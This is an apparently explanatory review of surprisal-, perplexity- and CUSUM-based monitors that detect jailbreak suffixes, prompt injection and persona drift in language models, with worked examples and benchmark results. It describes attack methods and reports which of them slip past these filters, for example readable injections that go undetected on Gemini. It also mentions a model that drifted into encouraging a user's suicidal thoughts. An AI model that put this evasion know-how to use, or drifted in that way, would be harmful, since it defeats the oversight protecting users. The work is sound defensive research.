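# Token surprisal as a runtime signal of persona drift and manipulation in language models

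## Surprisal, perplexity and what a monitor can see

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. It can also process text that someone else wrote, such as a user's message, and calculate how probable each token was based on the tokens before it. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so less probable tokens have higher surprisal.

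Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests and to answer in the character of a helpful assistant. But some users find wordings that get around the refusals, and a model can drift out of that character over a long conversation. Running a model already produces token probabilities, so researchers have asked whether a program could detect either failure by monitoring them during a conversation.

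### Surprisal and perplexity

Write x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of a text. The surprisal of the token at position t is

s(t) = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the model's probability for that token given everything before it. The natural logarithm gives surprisal in nats; papers that use base 2 report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and every tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3 nats.

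Take the sentence "The train leaves at noon", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| train | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| leaves | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| noon | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The surprisals add up to 12.21 nats, an average of 2.44 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, e^2.44, or about 11.5. On average, guessing each token of this sentence was about as hard as guessing among 11.5 equally likely options.

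If the sentence instead ends in "lettuce", with a probability of one in a million, that token has a surprisal of 13.8 nats and the perplexity of the sentence rises from 11.5 to 100. In a 500-token message of otherwise similar text, the same word would raise the perplexity by only about 2 per cent. Some perplexity filters score a prompt in small windows because a short anomaly has little effect on the average over a long text.

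Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *N-gram Language Models* with a toy language of three colour words. The text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 3 under a model that gives each colour the same probability, and 1.89 under a model that gives red a probability of 0.8. They add that perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. Context also matters, since a name that has already come up ten times in a conversation is far more probable than it was at its first appearance. Comparing turn 2 with turn 40 therefore requires a reference distribution, meaning a single model and prompt used to score all the text.

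### Entropy and the cost of a mismatch

Surprisal needs a token that has occurred. Entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made the basic measure of information, is the expected surprisal before the token arrives, averaged over everything it could be:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Suppose that after "The train leaves" only three words are possible: "at" with probability 0.5, "from" with 0.25 and "on" with 0.25. Their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39 nats. The average of these, weighted by probability, is the distribution's entropy, 1.04 nats. If we draw many words from this distribution, their average surprisal will approach this value.

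A real language model's distribution changes at every token and depends on all the tokens before it, which makes the result harder to prove. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that, as a text sampled from a model gets longer, its average surprisal still converges to the average entropy of the distributions its tokens were drawn from. They checked this on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling from the 100 most probable tokens at each step, and the two averages stayed within two standard deviations of each other throughout. The averages agree closely only over long texts. If single-token surprisals have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over ten tokens still varies by about 0.6 nats, and the average over a thousand by about 0.06.

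Text from a different source carries an extra cost. Imagine a second speaker who, after "The train leaves", picks "at" with probability 0.25, "from" with 0.25 and "on" with 0.5. This speaker's own entropy is again 1.04 nats. Scored under the first distribution, however, the speaker's words average 1.21 nats. The gap of 0.17 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the first distribution from the second. If q is the distribution that produced the text and p the one that scores it, then

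KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) ln [q(v) / p(v)]

average surprisal under p of text from q = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) explain it as the average number of extra bits needed to encode Kylo Ren's words with a code built for Darth Vader's. A persona monitor would use it in a similar way.

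Text from another source can have lower average surprisal under p than text drawn from p itself, because the divergence is added to the entropy of the source q, not to the entropy of p. For example, a third speaker who always says "at" has an entropy of zero and a divergence of 0.69 nats from the first distribution. This speaker's words therefore average 0.69 nats of surprisal under that distribution, compared with 1.04 nats for words drawn from the distribution itself.

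Mudireddy and colleagues found that the surprisal of an article from *Harper's Magazine* and of a text by ChatGPT o1 Pro was several standard deviations above the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's distributions along the same text. The surprisal of excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* was several standard deviations below it, because the model had memorised them. Four texts are a small sample, but they are enough to show that text the model did not write does not always have high surprisal. Excess surprisal is a cleaner measure. It is a text's surprisal under the reference distribution minus its surprisal under the distribution that produced it. Its average is the KL divergence between the two distributions, so a monotonous source does not distort it, but calculating it requires knowing the producing distribution.

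### Three streams of numbers

The surprisal of the user's tokens is the natural place for a monitor to look for strings that no person would type and for abrupt changes of language, format or style. The monitor can't compute excess surprisal for these tokens, because nobody knows the distribution that produced them. It has to use surprisal itself, or its difference from the model's entropy.

The average surprisal of the model's own tokens, scored under the live conversation, carries almost no information about character. This follows from the convergence result. A model that has slid into talking like a mystic samples from a distribution that already favours mystical words, so its surprisal stays close to its entropy, just as it did when the model talked like an assistant. The shift can appear only when the monitor scores the same words under a reference distribution, such as the same model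 with its original instructions and none of the intervening conversation. The operator has both distributions in this case and can compute the expected excess surprisal, which is a KL divergence, exactly. But a KL divergence reflects every difference between two distributions. A conversation about railways makes railway words more probable, and the reference lacks that context, so the excess rises even if the character hasn't changed. Inferring persona from surprisal therefore requires separating changes of character from changes of topic.

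The remaining stream is the entropy at each position, which does not depend on the token that follows. After "The train leaves" it is 1.04 nats whether the next word is "at" or "from". Entropy therefore reflects the state the text so far has put the model in, while surprisal reflects how well the next word fits. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, report that machine-made attack strings often raise this entropy and keep it high, even when the perplexity of the whole prompt is unremarkable. A rise in entropy does not prove an attack, since plenty of innocent text also leaves many continuations open.

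### What there is to detect

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safety training taught it to refuse. In one family of jailbreaks, the attacker appends an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search, to a request. The best-known search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how each round of GCG computes promising replacements for every position in the suffix, tries a random selection of them and keeps the best. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a version with a 20-token suffix and 500 search steps. GCG suffixes are typically gibberish with very high perplexity.

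Fluent jailbreaks avoid that giveaway. AutoDAN, another search method, builds its suffix one token at a time, selecting tokens for both readability and the attack's success. Others have no suffix and wrap the request in an invented scenario written in ordinary prose.

In multi-turn manipulation, the attacker pursues a harmful aim over several messages, each of which may look harmless alone. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of these attacks, classify monitors by whether they observe a single turn, a whole session or several linked sessions. They argue that a monitor that sees only single turns cannot catch an aim that only the sequence reveals. Even a whole session is not enough to detect some attacks, because the attacker splits the task across separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere.

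Persona drift can happen without an attacker. A model's persona is the character whose manner and values its output expresses, by default the Assistant, and drift is a gradual move away from that default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that coding and how-to questions kept three open models in the default persona, while emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own nature drew them out of it. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. They measured drift in activations, the model's internal numerical states, rather than in surprisal, so their work shows that drift occurs but not that token probabilities can detect it.

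### Counting hits and false alarms

Every detector in this field turns text into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of attacks and flags 5 per cent of harmless messages, and we run it on two sets of messages. One is a balanced test set, and the other resembles live traffic, with one attack in every hundred messages.

| Outcome | Balanced test | Live traffic |
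|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged (true positives) | 80 | 80 |
| Attacks missed (false negatives) | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless messages flagged (false positives) | 5 | 495 |
| Harmless messages passed (true negatives) | 95 | 9,405 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags: 5 out of 100, or 495 out of 9,900, so 5 per cent either way. Recall, the share of attacks it catches, is 80 per cent in both columns. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and here the columns part company. In the balanced test 80 of 85 alarms are right, or 94 per cent. In live traffic it is 80 of 575, or 14 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

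F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and it falls from 0.86 to 0.24 although the detector has not changed. Papers on jailbreak detection often report F1 on balanced sets, and such figures do not carry over to a service where attacks are rare.

Accuracy is an even worse measure. In the live column, this detector is right about 95 per cent of the time, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99 per cent of the time. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* warns against using accuracy when the target is rare.

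AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, and it requires no threshold. If two attacks score 3 and 5 and two harmless messages score 2 and 4, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, which makes it easy to compare across test sets, but a detector with a good AUROC can still have poor recall at the very low false-positive rates that a busy service needs.

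Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested whole-prompt perplexity on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. They deliberately chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of three fluent attack methods. On all six models they tried, the AUROC was within 0.04 of 0.5, the value for random guessing. This shows that perplexity can fail almost completely at detecting attacks, but not how often it fails on ordinary traffic.

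### Meaning and improbability

The usual safeguard against all of this is a content filter, a classifier such as Llama Guard that judges a message or reply by its meaning. Surprisal instead measures how improbable the text is, so it can be low for harmful text and high for harmless text. A request for bomb-making instructions in plain English is fluent, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed that malicious requests without a suffix produce about the same entropies as normal ones. A pasted list of part numbers is harmless but highly improbable.

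Surprisal might add to a content filter's judgement of meaning when an attacker has optimised a string to fool the filter itself, or when a score that takes little compute can spare the operator from running a more demanding classifier on every message. A more ambitious hope is that tracking surprisal across a whole conversation can expose shifts of identity that content filters miss because each message passes on its own. This is still a hypothesis, and most measurements so far cover single prompts, on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

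## Perplexity filters on prompts, windows and single tokens

The simplest surprisal-based detectors are static, meaning they check each finished message separately against a fixed threshold. Some give the whole prompt a single score, some score each stretch of about ten tokens, and others label every token.

The basic designs date from the second half of 2023, within months of when GCG was published. Researchers at the time wanted to stop attacks that used a gibberish suffix, and several near-perfect results from that year hold for little beyond that kind of attack.

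### Whole prompts

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, computed the perplexity of each prompt under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The scoring model can differ from the model under attack because a random-looking suffix is improbable under almost any model of ordinary text.

The attack set combined 1,407 prompts generated by GCG with 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4. The GCG prompts came from 67 harmful objectives and took 50 hours to generate against the open chat model Vicuna-7B on one graphics processor. The harmless set contained about 175,000 prompts from seven datasets, including users' messages to GPT-4, reading passages with questions, reasoning problems and requests about Python code. Attacks made up less than 1 per cent of the combined prompts.

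Nearly 90 per cent of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and every one with a genuine attack suffix was above 200. GCG starts its search from a placeholder of 20 exclamation marks, and prompts that still contained it had perplexities below 18, because another exclamation mark is easy to predict after the first few. Alon and Kamfonas excluded these prompts because the placeholder jailbroke nothing in their tests. A repetitive string can therefore have very low perplexity even if hardly any user would type it.

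High perplexity alone was also a poor sign of an attack. Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short ones containing code, formulas, misspellings or foreign words. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also list technical documentation and specialist jargon. One-word messages such as "yes" and "continue" had no perplexity score because GPT-2 had no earlier text to predict them from. Alon and Kamfonas scored each message on its own, although such replies can be highly predictable within a conversation.

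The harmless prompts with huge perplexities were mostly short, whereas a GCG prompt is fairly long because it consists of a complete request plus a suffix. They therefore gave both perplexity and length in tokens to LightGBM, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. With these two inputs, the trees in effect divide a chart of perplexity against length into rectangles and classify the prompts in some of them as attacks.

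They measured the results by F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without the human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| LightGBM on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The best possible single threshold was 997, so the middle row is about as good as a plain filter could get on this data. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, and its F2 leaves room for only one or two false alarms among some 26,000 harmless prompts. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. (The paper's text blames these for every miss, but its table of results also lists the four machine-made ones.)

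The classifier succeeded partly because it learned where one kind of attack, a short harmful request plus a GCG suffix, falls on the chart. The experiment did not test a five-token suffix or a suffix at the end of a long document. The human-written jailbreaks are a harder problem because they fall in the same region as ordinary prompts on both measures, and no choice of rectangles could have separated them.

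Jain and colleagues tried a simpler version in the same year. Their filter uses the protected model itself to compute perplexity and needs no trained classifier. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so none of those requests can trigger the filter. The model's own training is supposed to handle plain requests, and the filter only has to detect the suffix that defeats that training.

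Without a filter, the suffixes succeeded 96 per cent of the time on Guanaco-7B, 79 per cent on Vicuna-7B, 70 per cent on Falcon-7B, 12 per cent on MPT-7B and 4 per cent on ChatGLM-6B. With the filter on, no attack prompts passed on the first four models, and 1 per cent passed on ChatGLM-6B. The filter had less to prevent on MPT-7B and ChatGLM-6B, where most attacks failed without it.

Setting a threshold at the maximum perplexity in a collection has a weakness: the threshold depends entirely on the single highest-perplexity prompt. AdvBench requests are all short, similar English sentences, so a threshold taken from them tends to flag other kinds of text. Jain and colleagues found that it flagged many everyday instructions.

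### Windows

A whole-prompt filter works well against a suffix on a short request. Suppose ordinary tokens have a surprisal of 3 nats each and the 20 tokens of a suffix have 8 nats each. The average surprisal of a prompt with n tokens, including the suffix, is then 3 + 100/n nats.

| Prompt length in tokens | Average surprisal (nats) | Perplexity of whole prompt | Perplexity of a 10-token window inside the suffix |
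|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.5 | 245 | 2,981 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 33 | 2,981 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 22 | 2,981 |

The same text without a suffix would have a perplexity of 20. A filter with a threshold of 4 nats would catch this suffix only in prompts shorter than 100 tokens. The suffix has the same average surprisal in all three rows, so a ten-token window inside it averages 8 nats however long the prompt is.

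Jain and colleagues also tested a windowed filter, which cuts the prompt into consecutive chunks of ten tokens and raises an alarm if any chunk has a higher perplexity than every chunk in AdvBench. It stopped all the unadapted suffixes on all five models. But the plain filter had already stopped almost all of them, because the requests were so short that the suffix dominated the average.

A very short window gives a noisy score because an average over a few tokens varies widely. But a window longer than the suffix dilutes the score again. In the example, a 40-token window over the suffix would average at most 5.5 nats.

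Another drawback of fixed chunks is that an anomaly can fall across a boundary. If a ten-token string at 8 nats lies half in one chunk and half in the next, both chunks average 5.5 nats. A 20-token suffix always fills at least one whole chunk, so this matters only for shorter strings.

A sliding window removes the boundary problem. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, a paper mostly about a new attack, used a sliding-window detector that they call MaxPPL. It moves a window of W tokens along the prompt one token at a time and keeps the highest perplexity:

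MaxPPL(prompt) = max over t of exp[(1/W) × (s(t) + s(t+1) + … + s(t+W−1))]

The extra cost is trivial, because the scoring model computes each surprisal s(t) once and the rest is addition.

They set W to 10. After finding that some models make better scorers than others, they used a separate scorer, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training against harmful output. To set the threshold, they took 600 harmless prompts from three public instruction datasets and chose the value that only three of them (0.5 per cent) exceeded. Because the threshold depends on so few extreme cases, a different 600 prompts might have produced a different one.

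The test used 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on two of the target models, without and with the filter.

| Attack | What it does to the request | Vicuna-13B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves it in plain English | 34.0% → 34.0% | 43.4% → 42.8% |
| GCG | Adds a gibberish suffix | 89.9% → 0% | 79.3% → 0% |
| SAA | Adds a long fixed template and a suffix | 84.9% → 3.1% | 82.4% → 3.1% |
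| AutoDAN | Adds a long template, refined by a genetic algorithm | 89.3% → 0% | 61.6% → 0% |
| PAIR | Has another model rephrase it repeatedly | 66.0% → 18.9% | 56.6% → 18.9% |
| TAP | Rephrases it along several branches at once | 70.0% → 14.5% | 69.8% → 20.1% |

(This AutoDAN is unrelated to the suffix-building attack of the same name.)

The success rates of GCG and AutoDAN fell to zero on all 13 models in the study. The AutoDAN result is more surprising because its templates are fluent and make the prompt about 40 to 75 times longer, which keeps the average perplexity low. Yet almost every AutoDAN prompt contained a ten-token stretch above the threshold. Mura and colleagues also found such local spikes in the wordy prompts of PAIR and TAP. Length alone may explain some of this, since a 40-token prompt contains 31 windows of ten tokens and a 2,000-token prompt contains 1,991. The longer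 prompt therefore has many more chances to exceed any given threshold, whether or not it is an attack.

The plain requests in the first row passed almost untouched, and Vicuna still answered a third of them. A low success rate after filtering can therefore mean that the filter removes the attack's added text well but leaves the request as harmful as before.

Taking the maximum also discards every window's score except the highest. A ten-token serial number and a 20-token suffix can get the same score, although the suffix keeps surprisal high for twice as long. Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that isolated spikes do not by themselves identify a sustained change, and their detector uses a CUSUM to add up deviations over time.

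### Single tokens

Window filters locate an anomaly only to within the length of the window. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to mark the exact tokens. A threshold on each token's surprisal would also flag the many rare names and unexpected words in ordinary text. An adversarial suffix differs from ordinary text because its improbable tokens come in a row.

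The method compares two explanations for each token. Either the token is ordinary, and a language model's probability for it applies, or it belongs to an attack string, which is modeled as a uniform random draw from all printable tokens. If there are N printable tokens, each has a surprisal of ln N under the second explanation. Real search methods such as GCG do not draw tokens uniformly, but their actual distribution is too complicated to write down.

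The detector then looks for the set of labels with the lowest total cost, where

- a token with the label "ordinary" costs its surprisal s(t)
- a token with the label "attack" costs ln N + μ
- every change of label between neighbouring tokens costs λ

The parameter μ encodes a prior assumption about how common attack tokens are, and a negative μ makes the detector more likely to label a token as an attack. The parameter λ sets how strongly the detector favours unbroken runs of the same label. Hu and colleagues use μ = −1 and λ = 20 by default.

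Suppose there are 20,000 printable tokens, so ln N is 9.9 and the "attack" label carries a penalty of 8.9 nats per token. If a prompt ends with a 20-token suffix at 11 nats per token, labelling the suffix as an attack lowers the total penalty by 2.1 nats per token, or 42 nats. The one change of label where the suffix begins adds 20. The net reduction is 22 nats, so the detector marks the suffix as an attack.

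A single rare word of 14 nats in the middle of a sentence keeps its "ordinary" label, because labelling it "attack" would save 5.1 nats but require two label changes, one before the word and one after it, which would add a penalty of 40. The penalty also prevents gaps in a suffix labelled "attack". If one of the suffix's tokens is fairly predictable, at 8 nats, labelling it "ordinary" would save 0.9 nats and again add a penalty of 40, so the token keeps its "attack" label.

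With these settings, marking a suffix of nine tokens at 11 nats each saves only 18.9, so the suffix goes unmarked. The suffix from the earlier example, at 8 nats per token, also goes unmarked at any length, because its tokens are more probable than a blind draw even after the discount. A window filter with a lower threshold would catch this second suffix.

The method reduces to the simpler filters at the extremes of λ. When λ is zero, the detector labels each token independently. When λ is infinite, all tokens must have the same label, so the detector becomes a whole-prompt filter that compares the average surprisal with ln N + μ. For values in between, the detector determines the length of the suspicious stretch itself, so nobody has to choose a window.

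Hu and colleagues use dynamic programming to find the best labelling, because a 40-token prompt has about a trillion possible labellings, too many to try one by one. The program goes through the prompt from left to right and keeps two numbers, the lowest score of any labelling so far that ends in "ordinary" and the lowest score of any that ends in "attack". Each new token updates both. At the end, the program picks the lower score and traces its labels backwards. The work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. The first token has a high surprisal merely because nothing precedes it, so the method gives it the same probability under both explanations, and its label depends on the second token alone.

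A second version of the detector gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. It weights every possible labelling of the tokens by exp(−cost) and sums the weights to calculate the probability that each token belongs to an attack and the probability that the prompt contains any attack tokens. For one request about stealing from a charity, the probability of no attack string was 0.99997 without a GCG suffix and about 10⁻²⁷ with one. Such extreme figures depend heavily on the assumption of blind draws, so operators should not treat them as real error rates.

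Hu and colleagues ran their main test on 107 attacks, made by adding GCG suffixes to plain requests, and 107 harmless plain requests. The scorer was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which needs less than a gigabyte of memory and no GPU. Both versions classified all 214 prompts correctly. On individual tokens, the probabilistic version had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.98, for an F1 of 0.94. With Llama 2 models as scorers and tuned settings, the token F1 rose above 0.99.

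Perfect scores were easier to reach on this set because every harmless prompt was a short, well-formed English request, which looks very different from a GCG suffix. The set had no code, formulas or foreign languages, which could have confused the detector. The method still has an advantage over a window, because it shows an operator which part of a message caused the alarm.

### Cheaper scorers

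All these detectors need a neural language model to supply the surprisals. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced it with a table of counts. Their model is a bigram model, the simplest kind of n-gram model that uses any context. It estimates the probability of a token from the one token before it:

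p(w | v) = count of v followed by w / count of v

If "train" occurred a million times in the corpus and "leaves" followed it 20,000 times, the probability of "leaves" after "train" would be 0.02, a surprisal of 3.9 nats. The model adds one to the count of every possible pair to avoid zero probabilities, so a word that never follows "train" would have a probability of about one in a million, a surprisal of 13.8 nats.

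The counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, code and other text. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along each prompt, computes the perplexity of the seven pairs in it and raises an alarm if any window exceeds 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9 per cent of windows of natural text would pass. It corresponds to an average of 10.6 nats per pair, which is higher than for a uniform guess among the 32,000 tokens of the Llama 2 vocabulary that the table uses. With the invented counts above, five of the seven pairs would have to be absent from the corpus to raise an alarm if the other two had about 4 nats each.

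Even at such a lenient threshold, none of the 95 GCG suffixes passed. With windows of only two tokens, however, more than 40 per cent of the attack strings got through. Longer n-grams did not help. Most sequences of five or six tokens are missing from even a trillion-token corpus, so natural text also gets many zero counts and is harder to distinguish from gibberish.

Looking up pairs in a table doesn't require a graphics processor. The score doesn't depend on which model the operator wants to protect, so results on different models are comparable, and anyone can check which pairs raised it. On ordinary instructions, the score correlates well with perplexity under Llama 2 7B.

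The bigram filter had little effect, however, on attacks that produce fluent text, including the template-based AutoDAN, which Mura and colleagues' detector had stopped completely. The difference in scorers may explain this, although the two studies also differ in other ways, including how strict their thresholds were. A bigram model can detect only unusual word pairs, whereas a neural model can also give a low probability to a phrase made of common word pairs if it does not fit what came before it.

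Some obfuscated text can be detected without calculating probabilities. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes measuring the average number of characters per token, which needs only the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Tokenisers give frequent strings a token of their own and break rare ones into pieces. "The train leaves at noon" has 24 characters, so if it takes five tokens, the average is 4.8. Shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet gives "Gur genva yrnirf ng abba", which has the same length but might take 12 tokens, for an average of 2. A prompt with an unusually low average is probably written in a code or cipher. An attack in ordinary words would have a normal average, so the filter would miss it.

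### Readable and unreadable attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on commercial models as part of a wider study of defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will retrieve, such as an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a user asks Gemini to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scored only the retrieved email, with its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless emails.

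Three methods produced the planted text. Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens, much like a GCG suffix. TAP and Actor Critic use a model to write attacks and revise them based on feedback, and they produce instructions in readable English.

| Method | Planted text | Detected on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Detected on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Unreadable | 75% | 68.75% |
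| Actor Critic | Readable | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Readable | 0% | 0% |

Of the window lengths that Shi and colleagues tried, 20 tokens worked best on unreadable text. With that window, the filter detected 81 per cent of attack strings with no false positives, and 90.5 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.5 to 1 per cent. These percentages may come from a small number of strings, since 11 out of 16 would give the 68.75 per cent figure and 19 out of 21 would give 90.5 per cent. The zeros for readable text are less open to doubt because they recur across two methods and two models.

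Shi and colleagues later tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0, with the attack text planted in calendar entries. They generated the attacks without regard to the filter, set it to the same 1 per cent false-positive rate, and reported the success rate of the best attack from each method. With the filter on, the rate fell from 100 to 99.8 per cent for TAP and from 96.8 to 65.4 per cent for Actor Critic.

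Against the filter, the best Beam Search string still succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time, compared with 98.6 per cent without a defence, even though the filter is meant to catch this kind of text. This need not contradict the detection rates on Gemini 1.5, which measure the share of all strings that the filter flagged. If a filter stops three out of four strings, an attacker who generates twelve will have three left on average, and can use the best of them on every target.

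## Detecting a sustained change in the token stream

A detector can tell a suffix from a brief spike by adding up deviations as tokens arrive. The usual method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Inspectors wanted to notice quickly when a machine had gone out of adjustment, without stopping production for every odd part.

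Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the test to prompts. Their change-point detection (CPD) method, CPD Online, tracks the entropy at each position while the model reads the user's message. It uses only the next-token probabilities from the model's ordinary pass over the text and needs no training or second model.

### From entropies to an alarm

CPD Online estimates the normal level of entropy from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions at the start of every conversation. It takes the median entropy over those tokens as the centre, μ. For the spread, σ, it uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that centre:

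μ = median of the system-prompt entropies

σ = 1.4826 × median of |H − μ|

The factor 1.4826 makes σ equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution.

Medians keep a few unusual positions from distorting the baseline. Suppose a very short system prompt has entropies of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 nats. The median is 2 and σ is about 1.5, whereas the mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 2.9. A user token with an entropy of 5 nats is 2.0 units above the baseline when measured with the median and σ. It would be only 0.6 units above with the mean and standard deviation, because the 9-nat position inflates both.

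The detector converts each entropy in the user's message into such a standardised deviation, Z(t) = (H(t) − μ) / σ, and keeps a running total:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + Z(t) − k), starting from W(0) = 0

The detector subtracts the constant k, called the slack, at every token. The total W cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet stretch does not delay the detection of a later attack. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h and dates the change to the token after W was last zero.

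Here is an example with k = 0 and h = 3:

| Token | Deviation Z | Running total W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The alarm comes at token 6. The total was last zero at token 2, so the estimated start of the change is token 3. None of the deviations is large on its own. A single spike of 2.5 followed by deviations of −1 gives totals of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, with no alarm. With a slack of 0.5, the sequence in the table would reach only 1.5 and would also raise no alarm.

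CPD Online ranks prompts by the highest value that W reaches. This equals the largest sum of Z − k over any run of consecutive tokens. In the example, that run is tokens 3 to 6. A window filter finds the highest average over a fixed number of consecutive tokens. CUSUM instead finds the highest total over a run of any length, so a weak deviation can score as high as a strong one if it lasts longer.

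Real thresholds are much higher than 3. Alshaalan and Rodrigues show an h of 43.9 for Llama 2 7B with k = 0. If the total starts at zero, a suffix that raises entropy by one unit per token would trigger the alarm after 44 tokens, and a 20-token suffix would have to raise it by an average of 2.2 units per token. In their plots, the total rises abruptly after a GCG suffix starts and more gradually for fluent attacks.

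When k = 0, a long harmless document can also cause an alarm without any change in the text. If its deviations average zero, the total has no downward drift and wanders at random above zero. If the deviations were also independent, with a standard deviation of 1, the total would reach the threshold after an average of about 43.9², or 1,900, tokens.

### How quickly an alarm can come

For each token, classical CUSUM adds the log-likelihood ratio ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)] to a running total, where p₀ is the distribution of the observation x before the change and p₁ is its distribution after. Observations lower the total on average before the change and raise it afterward.

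Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies this theory to a different change in a token stream, the point at which a model starts making things up. A classical result limits how fast any detector can react:

average delay ≥ ln γ / KL(p₁‖p₀)

where γ is the average number of normal tokens between false alarms. Suppose an operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, so that ln γ is 9.2. If each changed token supplies 0.5 nats of evidence, the delay is at least 18 tokens. With 0.1 nats it is at least 92, so a short attack that barely alters the distribution could end before any detector had enough evidence. The bound is approximate at realistic values of γ, and its simple form assumes independent observations.

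Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that CPD Online has no such guarantee, because entropy is not a likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens depend on each other. They also set k = 0 by default, whereas Itkin gives the textbook rule of setting k midway between the average scores of normal and changed tokens.

### The test on perplexity-matched prompts

CPD Online's main test used the matched prompts on which whole-prompt perplexity did no better than guessing. Each of the 1,012 attacks is a malicious request followed by a machine-generated suffix.

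| Attack | Prompts | How it makes the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 200 | Replaces tokens in a string of fixed length |
| AutoDAN | 200 | Adds one readable token at a time |
| AdvPrompter | 312 | Has a small model, trained for the purpose, write it |
| BEAST | 100 | Extends several promising candidates in parallel |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 200 | Recombines good candidates with a genetic algorithm |

AutoDAN-HGA is a variant of the AutoDAN method that writes templates, and here its text comes after the request. The attackers optimised some of the GCG suffixes to get past Llama Guard as well.

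Alshaalan and Rodrigues drew half of their 1,012 harmless prompts from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a set of varied instructions. They matched the perplexities of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attack methods. They set each threshold on four fifths of the prompts, tested it on the remaining fifth and rotated through all five parts. For comparison, they ran window filters of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens and reported the best for each model.

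| Model | Best window | F1, window | F1, CPD Online | AUROC, window | AUROC, CPD Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15 tokens | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10 tokens | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
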